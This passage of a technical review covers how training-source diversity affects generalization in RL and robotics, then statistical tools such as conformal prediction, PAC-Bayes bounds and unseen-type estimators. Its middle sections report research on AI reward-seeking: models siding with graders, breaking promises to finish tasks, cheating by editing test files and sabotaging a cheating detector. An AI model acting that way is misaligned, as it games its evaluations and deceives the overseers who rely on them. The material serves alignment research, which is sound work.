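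Selection can favor a trait that covaries with high reward even if the trait does not cause it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on patterns of activity inside a language model during GRPO training on grade-school math problems. It follows three patterns: one that was initially more common in high-reward attempts, one that was less common in them, and one with no clear relation to reward.

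One version of the experiment held each attempt's trait score fixed. This removes the transmission term from the Price equation, so any change in the average over 20 training steps had to come from selection. The initial correlation with reward predicted the direction of selection, but the size and course of the change varied between patterns. The paper concludes that the Price equation describes the changes accurately. These tests used a single set of math problems, so they do not show how the variety of tasks affects selection.

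Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a more general framework called *trait selection decomposition*. It measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common.

Apollo Research and its co-authors verified the framework empirically in several RL setups. An accurate account of how traits changed in those runs lets researchers compare the pressures quantitatively. It does not by itself show whether diversity will produce reward-seeking in a new run, because that also depends on how well the strategies transfer between the new tasks.

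Apollo Research and its co-authors verified the framework empirically across several RL setups. An accurate account of how traits changed in those runs lets researchers compare the pressures quantitatively. It does not by itself establish whether diversity will produce reward-seeking in a new run, because that also depends on how well the strategies transfer between the new tasks.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

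If a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike in training, a test has to put them in a situation where they behave differently. Telling the model in its prompt what the grader prefers is an unreliable way to do this, because capable models may recognize that they are being tested. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

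Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by *synthetic document fine-tuning*. They trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, written as if some claim were true. The documents described what a grader or another party prefers but never showed an AI model acting on that preference, so the model had no examples of that behavior to imitate.

Describing only the grader's preference was not enough, because a model that learns the grader likes a certain coding style and then adopts it may have inferred that users like that style too. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that the documents attributed to European law, reasoning that the leadership must want to comply with the law.

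The final design therefore sets two parties against each other and uses two copies of the model. One copy reads that the grader prefers style f and the users prefer the opposite. The other reads the reverse. The measure is the difference

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the users prefer f)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To compare tasks, Højmark and colleagues convert the two rates to log-odds before subtracting, because a rate already near 0% or 100% cannot move much further.

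They first tried this on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, each version leaned toward the party it had been trained to please in every case. The gap was 81 percentage points when the grader-pleasing model had to choose between grader and user. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this partly to that version's weak training and partly to the original model's lean toward the grader.

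The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) from one o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three neutral choices of coding style, six pairs of parties and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. From the early to the late checkpoint, the average gap in the grader's favor grew against all three other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and European law). The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any stated preference.

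The growth was clear on short programming problems and on a task that involved a promise, but smaller and less certain on programming exercises in a realistic work environment and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma. Højmark and colleagues do not know why. The model may seek reward less in those settings, or it may recall the content of the documents less often.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model first had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had read the reverse. The two copies broke the promise at the following rates:

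| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than the model had before reading any documents, probably a side effect of every document drawing attention to honesty. This affects how often each copy broke the promise more than it affects the difference between them. The same contrast between checkpoints appeared in another task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

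Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. On short programming problems, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The cheating versions generally showed a larger gap than the originals on the three other sets of tasks too, although Kimi K2.5 did not on the task with the promise. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

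These experiments support the claim that RL can increase reward-seeking, but they don't test the effect of task diversity. The o3 checkpoints had different amounts of training, and nobody varied the number of tasks while holding the rest constant. The evidence that reward-seeking rises during ordinary training also comes from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji repeated the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not find the increase.

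The replication may have failed because Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking, or because the method is hard to apply. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure extensively before they got reliable results, and they warn that this would make a null result on a new model hard to interpret.

### Safety training in a single format

A developer cannot reward a model for ignoring the source of its reward, but can easily vary the format of the tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) show what can happen when safety training has only one format. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic that allowed cheating.

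The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. For example, it cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When it worked as a coding agent on a safety research project, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied ordinary safety training with prompts that resembled chat conversations. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in *agentic* tasks, where it takes actions with tools over many steps. Because every safety example was a chat, a model that behaved well only in chats would have earned the same reward as one that behaved well in general. The robot policies that tied a task to a camera angle had the same problem.

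Tests in the chat format alone would have missed the remaining misbehavior, just as testing in new kitchens from the same generator doesn't reveal an error in the contact model they share. More varied safety training was one remedy that worked. Another was *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. Cheating then no longer conflicts with the instructions, so learning to cheat is less likely to make the model disobedient in general. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy and note that it can still lead to undesirable behavior in new situations.

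Awareness of the grader may also limit how well safety training generalizes. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which training against scheming generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. A model that knows when it is being graded could learn what to do in those situations without changing its behavior elsewhere.

### Tasks written by language models

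Writing thousands of tasks by hand is slow, so developers often have a language model write them. All the tasks then come from the same source. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, examined how much language models vary when a question has many good answers. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver.

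Because each model repeats itself, generating more tasks with it may add few new ideas. Adding a second model may also help less than expected, because the models are similar. A developer can force variety in whatever the request specifies, such as the subject or the user's profession. But anything left unspecified, such as how an argument between colleagues unfolds or what counts as a difficult case, will tend to follow the models' shared habits.

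Models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one widely used collection of tests, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

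These shared errors matter when one language model grades another. Suppose that a model and its grader each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the grader will accept 6.7% of the model's wrong answers. If the grader is wrong on half of the questions that the model gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it will accept 30%. Training rewards the accepted errors, and adding tasks with the same weakness rewards them again.

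Using several models as authors and graders should help to the extent that they fail on different questions. As with the generated programs, mixing language models is likely to vary the failures more than changing the prompts would. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that this benefit could shrink as models improve, because the errors that different models still make increasingly overlap.

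### When training carries over to other tasks

Training tasks can produce broad improvement even when they share an author. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model at OpenAI on conversations written by a language model. Each conversation tested one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, in one of 12 domains, such as health, law or engineering. In one example, a manager wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, just to make their lights brighter for visitors. A good answer avoids the risky update or limits it to a few robots.

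This dataset crossed traits with domains, giving 180 possible combinations, so a model could not learn that honesty matters only in medicine. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response, but the format was always the same: a realistic situation, a response and a list of criteria.

These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture of RL tasks. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the standard mixture. On new conversations of the kind used in trait training, the trait-trained model averaged 0.607 and the comparison model averaged 0.406.

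The more informative test used 53 other evaluations, which many researchers had built with their own formats and grading procedures. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average improvement over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The model deceived less in tasks with tools, although the trait conversations had not trained it to behave well while using tools.

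In a narrower experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues restricted the 5% to conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. Another version, with no health or science conversations in its 5%, improved on health evaluations. At least on these tests, the improvements extended beyond the subject of the conversations.

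The 53 evaluations are not independent. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores on alignment evaluations had an average correlation of 0.107 across a range of OpenAI models. If the improvements were correlated to the same degree, the 53 evaluations would count as about eight independent ones. Eight mostly positive results would still be good evidence of transfer, but weaker evidence than 53 independent results would be.

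This result may differ from MacDiarmid and colleagues' because of what each model had learned beforehand. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model had already learned to cheat in agentic tasks when its chat training began, and that training corrected it only in chat. Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed the trait conversations into the standard training from the start. The two experiments also used different models and data, and no study has yet compared the two orders of training directly.

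Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the improvement. Prompts that encouraged harmful behavior lowered the trait-trained model's scores less than the other model's. In another test, they took a model with trait training and one without it, and trained both to give inaccurate medical advice. The trait-trained model declined somewhat less on health evaluations and much less on other alignment evaluations. But the model without trait training had received no RL, so some of this resistance may come from RL in general and not from the traits.

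Samyani and Jozdien repeated the central experiment with open models and their own conversations. With GPT-OSS-20B, the training again improved the traits in new domains, carried over to other alignment tests and made the model more resistant to harmful prompts. The effects were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their conversations may not have been good enough to improve those models, and that newer models have less room for improvement.

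A model may make broad gains on alignment tests because it has become more honest and careful, or because it has become better at recognizing what graders look for. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker can score highly on alignment evaluations, since every evaluation has a grader too. The resistance to harmful fine-tuning suggests that the training changed more than the model's ability to recognize what graders look for, though it does not rule out the second explanation. A more direct test would be to give two copies of the trait-trained model opposite beliefs about whether graders reward honesty, and see whether both still keep their promises.

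## Estimating performance in an environment not yet seen

The most informative test of OpenAI's trait-trained model used evaluations that other researchers had built. Similarly, to predict how any system trained on several sources will score in an environment from a new source, developers have to test it on sources left out of its training.

### Random splits and held-out sources

The usual test sets aside a random share of the environments. Suppose the kitchen team has kitchens from ten designers and holds back a random fifth of them. All ten designers still appear in training, so the test measures how well the robot does in new kitchens by those same designers. To estimate how well it would do in an eleventh designer's kitchens, the team has to train on nine designers' kitchens and test on the tenth's, then repeat this with each designer left out in turn and average the results.

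Lee and Benes (2026), in *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets*, measured both kinds of accuracy on the same 5,566 trees, for a network that identifies a tree's species from a laser scan. Different groups collected the benchmark's 25 datasets, using ground-based, mobile or airborne scanners. In the stricter test, the network had not trained on any trees of the test tree's species from the same dataset, but it had trained on at least 50 trees of that species from other datasets that used the same type of scanner.

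| Accuracy on the same trees | Random split | Source held out |
|---|---|---|
| All trees | 95% | 60% |
| Average over eight species | 82% | 36% |

The drop is smaller over all trees because two common conifers, which make up 90% of them, held up better than average.

Holding out a source also shrinks the training set, which alone could lower accuracy. To check this, Lee and Benes took one of their five groups of held-out datasets and retrained the network with the same number of trees of each species and scanner type removed at random instead. Accuracy was 94%, compared with 45% when the held-out datasets were removed. The network could have relied on the source, since 18 of the benchmark's 33 species occur in only one dataset. Even among Norway spruces, simple geometric measurements are enough to identify which of 12 datasets a scan came from with 91% accuracy.

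The gap depends on how much the sources differ. Lee and Benes trained another network on aerial scans from a single national program. Holding out whole forests lowered its accuracy from 94% to 81%, and they attribute about 9 points of the drop to the split itself and the rest to lost training data.

Detectors of malicious prompts show a similar gap. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless requests. For one model, the AUC was 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless requests, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognizing the dataset. But the gap remained among datasets that contained both.

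A random split is still the right test for a robot that will work only in kitchens by the same ten designers. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends deciding first what will be new at deployment, such as a patient, a device or a hospital, and then choosing the split to match. It also warns that estimates from held-out sites are very uncertain when there are few sites.

### When the robot has never failed

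Suppose the robot succeeds in all 300 of its test kitchens. If its true failure rate is p and the kitchens are independent, the probability of this result is (1−p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. For n kitchens it is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

which is about 1% for 300 kitchens.

If the 300 kitchens come from ten designers, 30 from each, and ρ is 0.5, the effective number of environments is 300/(1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 19. Using 19 instead of 300 raises the bound to about 15%.

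This substitution is an approximation because the effective number describes the variance of an average, whereas the bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures. That probability depends on how the failures are spread over the sources, which ρ only partly determines. The bounds below are for 300 successes in kitchens from ten independent designers, except that the first row ignores the designers.

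| Assumption | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| All 300 kitchens are independent | 1.0% |
| ρ = 0.5, with failure rates following a beta distribution across designers | 7.4% |
| ρ = 0.5, with no failures for most designers and 57% failures for the rest | 14.9% |
| Nothing assumed about ρ | 25.9% |

The third row is the least favorable pattern with ρ = 0.5, so 15% is a suitably cautious figure if ρ is 0.5. However, the team can't estimate ρ from these tests, because 300 identical scores have no variance to divide between designers and kitchens. It would have to estimate ρ from an earlier robot that sometimes failed, or from a graded measure such as the time this robot needed.

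The last row counts each designer as a single trial, so a bound of 1% requires 299 designers, however many kitchens each one builds. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) similarly finds that when researchers cut radio recordings into many segments, the bias and variance of the estimate depend on the number of independent recordings, not the number of segments.

### Conformal prediction for a new source

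*Conformal prediction* uses past results to set limits on the next one without assuming any particular distribution. It requires the results to be *exchangeable*, which means their order carries no information. The next result is then as likely as any earlier one to be the largest.

Suppose the team wants to promise customers that the robot will fetch a mug within a certain time. It has finished training the robot and timed it in 900 further kitchens, 100 from each of nine designers whose kitchens it did not use in training. These 900 times are not exchangeable with the time in a new designer's kitchen, because kitchens by one designer resemble each other. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, solve this by using one observation from each group. In the kitchens, an upper limit that holds with probability 1−α takes three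 steps:

1. Pick one kitchen at random from each of the k designers.
2. Sort the k times from shortest to longest.
3. Use the time in position (1−α)(k+1), rounded up, as the limit.

This works because a kitchen from a new designer is equally likely to take any of the k+1 places in the ranking. With nine designers, the 90% limit is in position 9, so it is the longest of the nine times. The 95% limit would be in position 10, but there are only nine times.

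No other method would give a finite 95% limit from the nine times without further assumptions. With k exchangeable sources, the new designer's kitchen takes longer than all the others with probability 1/(k+1), and the earlier times don't limit how much longer. A finite limit can therefore guarantee at most k/(k+1) coverage for a new source. If the team also wants a lower limit and splits the error equally between the two ends, it needs about twice as many sources.

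| Coverage for a new source | Sources needed, upper limit only | Sources needed, both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 |
| 99% | 99 | 199 |

Treating all 900 kitchens as exchangeable would seem to support 99.9% coverage.

Drawing one kitchen per designer ignores 891 of the 900 times, and a different draw could give a different limit. Dunn and colleagues therefore also average the p-values from many draws. This weakens the guaranteed coverage from 1−α to 1−2α, although in practice coverage stays close to 1−α.

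*Hierarchical conformal prediction*, which Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) review in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, uses all the times. Each designer's kitchens share a total weight of 1/(k+1) equally. The method places the remaining 1/(k+1), which represents the new designer, at infinity. The limit is the time at which the accumulated weight reaches 1−α. The finite times have a total weight of only k/(k+1), so the ceiling on coverage is the same.

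These guarantees also average over which sources the team happened to draw. With ten designers, the longest of ten times covers a new designer's kitchen with probability 10/11, or 91%, on average. But in 5% of draws of ten designers, the true coverage is below 74%. The same calculation gave the upper bound of 26% on the failure rate after ten designers without a failure.

### Covering most of a new source

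A builder who orders robots for a whole estate cares about most of its kitchens, not just one. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, provide a guarantee of this kind for predictions of a number. Their split method works as follows:

1. Divide the sources into two groups and train a model on the first.
2. For each source in the second group, find an error size that the model stays within on a share 1−α of the cases.
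3. Sort these error sizes and choose one by the ranking rule for exchangeable sources, with δ in place of α.

With probability at least 1−δ, the model's prediction is then within the chosen error of the true value for at least a fraction 1−α of the cases in a new source.

Duchi and colleagues tried this on 15 electrodes that measure dopamine, each with about 20,000 measurements. They used five electrodes at a time and tested on the other ten. Whenever they set δ below 0.33, the method returned the entire possible range, from 0 to 2,000 nanomolar. Five electrodes supply about 100,000 measurements, but splitting the electrodes in half leaves only two or three to calibrate the errors, and two electrodes support at most 2/3 coverage.

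Their second method avoids the division by leaving out one source at a time, training a model on the rest, and measuring that model's errors on the source left out. It then widens the final range to include the predictions of all the models. This method tended to give narrower ranges than the split method with five electrodes, but the split method did better on wildlife photographs from 50 camera traps.

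A few labeled cases from the new source can narrow the range further. Duchi and colleagues use them to estimate how large that source's errors tend to be, and scale the range accordingly. Mallick and colleagues developed a method for a similar situation, in which surveyors have completed a few interviews in a new area. In the kitchen example, the robot's first few attempts in a customer's home could serve the same purpose.

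### PAC-Bayes bounds for robot policies

Conformal prediction needs sources that the team did not use in training. PAC-Bayes bounds can instead use the training environments themselves, because they include a charge for fitting them. The approach of Majumdar and colleagues starts with a probability distribution P₀ over policies, called the *prior*, which the developer must choose before seeing the environments. The developer then draws N environments independently from an unknown distribution, simulates policies in them, and chooses a new distribution P over policies. If costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of environments,

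expected cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

The bound averages over policies drawn from P and over new environments from the same distribution, so it does not guarantee success in any particular environment. KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as P differs more from the prior P₀. In one experiment, the prior gave equal weight to 50 steering rules for a robot driving among obstacles, so putting all of P's weight on one rule would add ln 50, or about 3.9, to the numerator.

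Majumdar and colleagues report a slightly tighter version of this bound. So do Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, where they take the prior from human demonstrations. Their guarantees hold with 99% probability, and the table compares them with success in new simulated environments.

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
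|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Avoiding obstacles | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Grasping varied objects | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% |
| Pushing boxes (easier version) | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% |

The obstacle results show that the bounds tighten as N grows, but N must count independent environments. Ren and colleagues divided 50 mug shapes among demonstrations, training and testing, then rescaled them at random. The 500 training environments therefore contain fewer than 50 original shapes. With 50 independent environments, even a policy that never failed in training could be guaranteed a success rate of only about 86%. The measured success rate of 98.4% suggests that the robot handles new shapes well, but the 93.0% guarantee strictly applies only to further rescaled copies of the training shapes.

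*PAC-DP* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion policies, a newer kind of policy that produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. In tests that included a real robot arm, its policies succeeded more often than standard diffusion policies, particularly with little training data.

### When deployment is not another draw

Conformal prediction for a new source assumes that the next source is exchangeable with the earlier ones, and PAC-Bayes bounds make the stronger assumption that sources are drawn independently from one distribution. Sources can differ greatly and still be exchangeable. Exchangeability fails if something sets the new source apart from the others in advance, which is likely when different processes select the test sources and the deployment site.

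Suppose the team recruits 19 designers through a robotics conference and promises that the robot will fetch a mug within the longest time the team measured. For another designer from the same conference, the promise fails at most 5% of the time on average. If all the failures occur in old buildings, and old buildings are four times as common among customers as among the conference's designers, a 5% failure rate rises to 20%. More generally, if no type of source is more than w times as common in deployment as in the population the team sampled, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of w. If customers have a type of kitchen that the team's recruiting could never produce, no such w exists and the guarantee does not cover them.

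*Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* describes the same problem in biomedical data. If the data used to build a classifier do not represent the datasets it is later used on, the cross-validation estimate can be far from its actual performance. Holding out sources fixes this only for differences that exist among the available sources, so it cannot show the effect of a new camera height if every designer used the same one.

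The robot experiments include a deployment of this kind, since both policies learned entirely in simulation and then ran on a real arm. In three runs of Ren and colleagues' mug task, the arm grasped 25, 25 and 24 of 25 real mugs, in line with the guarantee of 93.0%. In the easier box-pushing task, it succeeded with 80.0%, 86.7% and 93.3% of 15 boxes, against a guarantee of 88.8%. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect images from the real depth camera and small differences in dynamics caused the shortfall. That is plausible, but 39 successes in 45 trials could easily occur by chance even if the true rate were 88.8%. In both tasks, the guarantee covers further simulated environments but not the real arm.

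Majumdar and colleagues extended their bound to every deployment distribution within a stated Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training distribution. In their example, the test obstacles tended to be larger than the training ones. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 93.0% for the training distribution and 80.3% for any distribution within the stated divergence. The measured success rate on the larger obstacles was 91.8%. However, the developer has to know the divergence between the deployment and training distributions, and it is infinite if deployment includes anything that had zero probability in training.

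A team can test exchangeability once it has results from deployment. If a new source is exchangeable with k earlier ones, it has the worst result with probability 1/(k+1). One new source doing worse than all ten earlier ones is weak evidence against exchangeability, since it would happen by chance one time in 11. If the first three customers all have worse results than all ten earlier sources, the evidence is strong, because the probability of this under exchangeability is 1 in 286. Good results in a few homes do not establish exchangeability, because those homes may not include a rare type of kitchen.

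*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) uses a classifier to look for systematic differences between sources of heart recordings. This check can show that a new source looks unusual before anyone has measured performance on it. But a classifier could tell almost any of Lee and Benes's datasets from the others, so the team has to check whether the new source differs from the earlier ones more than they differ from each other.

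### Choosing a model on the held-out sources

Testing on held-out sources gives a fair estimate for one finished model. If the team tests many versions of the robot on the same held-out designers and keeps the best, that version's score will usually be too high, because it is partly due to luck with those designers.

The zero-failure bound shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a version of the robot fails in the kitchens of 30% of all designers. Its chance of passing a test with ten designers is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. But if the team tries 20 such versions and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 44%. If one does, the team would claim a failure rate below 26% for a robot whose true rate is 30%. In practice, different versions tend to fail in the same kitchens, so the chance that at least one passes is lower than 44%.

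PAC-Bayes bounds account for this choice because they hold for every distribution P at once and become looser as P moves further from the prior. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer changes the prior after seeing how the policies performed.

For other methods, *nested cross-validation* separates choosing a version from testing it. The team sets one designer aside and chooses the best version by holding out each of the other nine in turn. It retrains that version on all nine, tests it on the designer it set aside, and repeats this for each designer. With ten designers and 20 versions, this takes 10 × (9 × 20 + 1) = 1,810 training runs. Reserving a few designers for a single final test takes fewer runs, but the result will be less precise.

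Nested cross-validation can change the performance estimate only slightly when the dataset is large and there are few choices to make. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* reports an AUC of 0.814 with nested cross-validation and 0.818 to 0.821 without it, for models that predicted deaths in hospital on a dataset of 41,121 cases. The comparison did not hold out whole hospitals. With only ten sources, luck has much more influence on which version looks best.

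How a team chooses a model also affects how well that model works in new environments. *A generalizable 29-mRNA neural-network classifier for acute bacterial and viral infections* compares two ways of choosing, using 18 studies of patients' gene activity. The researchers chose models on some of the studies and tested them on the rest. Scores fell substantially in the new studies when the researchers chose by ordinary cross-validation, but much less when they chose by leaving out one study at a time. In most cases, the models chosen the second way also did better in the new studies.

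## Estimating how much variation has not been seen

Testing on held-out sources measures how well a robot handles the differences among the sources a team already has, but not how many other differences exist. Ecologists have a similar problem when they collect insects in a rainforest and want to estimate how many species they missed. They rely mainly on the rarest species in the catch, because those are most like the species they missed.

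### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose the kitchen team visits 1,000 randomly chosen homes and notes the type of drawer handle in each. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next home has a type not seen so far. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of draws and f₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once. If 30 types occurred once, the missing mass is about 3%.

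The formula works because it is a form of leave-one-out testing. If we remove one of the 1,000 homes at random, its handle type is absent from the other 999 only if that type occurred once, which has probability 30/1,000. The formula needs no assumption about how many types exist or how common they are, but it does not give the number of missing types. A missing mass of 3% could be 30 types that each occur in one home in 1,000, or 30,000 types that each occur in one home in a million.

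The estimate requires independent draws. Suppose instead that the 1,000 kitchens come from ten designers, and that each designer uses ten types of handle ten times each. No type occurs exactly once, so the estimate is zero. That is reasonable for another kitchen by one of the same ten designers. But if every designer has different favorites, an eleventh designer's handles could all be new. Like a random split, leaving out one kitchen does not simulate a new designer.

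### Counting by source

The *Chao2* estimator applies this idea to the number of unseen types. It ignores how often a type occurs within a source and records only which sources contain it. With m sources, Q₁ types found in exactly one source and Q₂ found in exactly two, the estimate is

unseen types ≥ ((m−1)/m) · Q₁² / (2Q₂)

With ten sources, 40 types found in exactly one source and 10 found in exactly two, the estimate is 0.9 × 1,600/20 = 72 unseen types. A common approximation leaves out the factor of 0.9 and gives 80.

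The bound comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If p is the probability that a source contains a given type, then, summing over all types,

( Σ p(1−p)^(m−1) )² ≤ Σ (1−p)^m · Σ p²(1−p)^(m−2)

Apart from constant factors, the sum on the left is the expected value of Q₁, and the two on the right are the expected number of unseen types and the expected value of Q₂. The two sides are equal if all types are equally likely to appear in a source. If some are much rarer than others, the true number of unseen types is higher. The team knows only the observed counts, not their expected values, so 72 is an estimate of a lower bound and could be too high by chance.

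The same counts help to predict what more sources would add. If U is the estimated number of unseen types, t further sources should reveal about

U · [ 1 − (1 − Q₁/(mU + Q₁))^t ]

new types. In the example, an eleventh designer should bring about four, and ten more designers should bring about 30 of the 72. Finding 90% of them would take about 43 more designers, although ecologists usually advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample.

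Chao2 requires independent sources, just as Good–Turing requires independent draws. If the ten designers work in five pairs, and both members of a pair order from the same catalog, every type occurs in at least two sources. Q₁ and the estimate of unseen types are then both zero. The team would have to treat each catalog, rather than each designer, as a source.

### Forecasts from software fuzzing

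Software testers have tried these estimators on a large scale. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to make it crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treated each input as a captured insect and the path it takes through the program's code as its species. The fuzzer in that study, AFL, makes new inputs by randomly altering old ones.

The table shows a week of testing on a library that reads JPEG images. The last column gives the number of undiscovered paths implied by Chao1, a version of the estimator for cases where each input belongs to one type.

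| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Taken once | Taken twice | Estimated paths left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 64 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 1,427 |
| 24 hours | 125 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 42 | 107 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | not reported | not reported | 16 |

The fuzzer found 448 more paths after the first 12 hours, about a third of the number estimated at that point. After 24 hours it found about 300 more, nearly three times the new estimate. Even so, the first estimate correctly suggested that it was worth continuing, and the second that the fuzzer had already found most of the paths it could reach in a week.

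The fuzzer never crashed the library. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good–Turing estimate is then an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes an error, because any such input would be a new type. After 12 hours the bound was about seven in a million. If the inputs had been independent, the 3/n rule for tests without failures would have given a bound about 150 times lower. The Good–Turing bound is looser because it counts every new path as a possible error, and most new paths are harmless. It is more useful as a measure of how much of the program's behavior remains untested.

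Böhme then ran ten 100-hour tests on each of six programs. The estimated total number of paths came within 10% of its final value in the first 12 hours for four programs, and took 48 hours for the other two. From the 18th hour onward, forecasts of the fuzzer's path count 30 minutes to four hours ahead were accurate to within 2%.

The 10% figure is less impressive than it seems because the final value was itself an estimate, made after 100 hours. For one program that reads XML files, the average results after six hours implied about 8,900 paths in total. Böhme ran those tests for 800 hours, and by then the fuzzer had found an average of more than 10,800 paths.

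### Sampling that changes as it goes

AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and makes further inputs from it. This *adaptive sampling* changes the probability of each type during the test, but the estimators are based on fixed probabilities. Many file formats begin with particular bytes, and a program rejects any file without them. The discovery curve can flatten out until the fuzzer happens to produce those bytes, and then rise steeply. This kind of effect made the estimated total too low for about the first 18 hours in tests of the JPEG library. In another test of the same library, a forecast made after 10 minutes was that 71.7% of the code would be executed by minute 15, but the true figure was 83.3%.

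Böhme found that the bias shrank as new discoveries became rarer. He compares the problem to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. The rare species found in other forests are little help in estimating how many species live in Madagascar.

Methods that choose a robot's training environments according to its performance are adaptive too. If a method keeps returning to mazes with high regret, the number of maze types that occurred once depends partly on the method's choices. If a team instead tests systematically and never builds the same combination of factors twice, every combination occurs once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 100% however many combinations the team has covered.

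The estimates also depend on what counts as a type. If the kitchen team records handles only as bars or knobs, it will soon conclude that nothing is missing. If it measures them to a tenth of a millimeter, nearly every handle will be a new type. A useful definition separates handles that require different grips and ignores other differences. Even then, people make mistakes in sorting. In a study Böhme cites, experts judging whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time.

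Finally, Böhme notes that all the estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. Similarly, estimates of unseen variation based on simulated kitchens exclude any homes that the generator could never produce.

### Comparing training data with deployment data

A team that has some deployment data can directly measure how it differs from the training data. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides this difference into two parts. *Diversity shift* comes from features that occur only in training or only in deployment, such as a camera height that no training kitchen had. *Correlation shift* comes from features that occur in both but predict different answers, such as white cabinets that always had bar handles in training but often have knobs in deployment.

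Let p be the training distribution, q the deployment distribution, z a feature that does not determine the right answer, and y the answer. The two measures are

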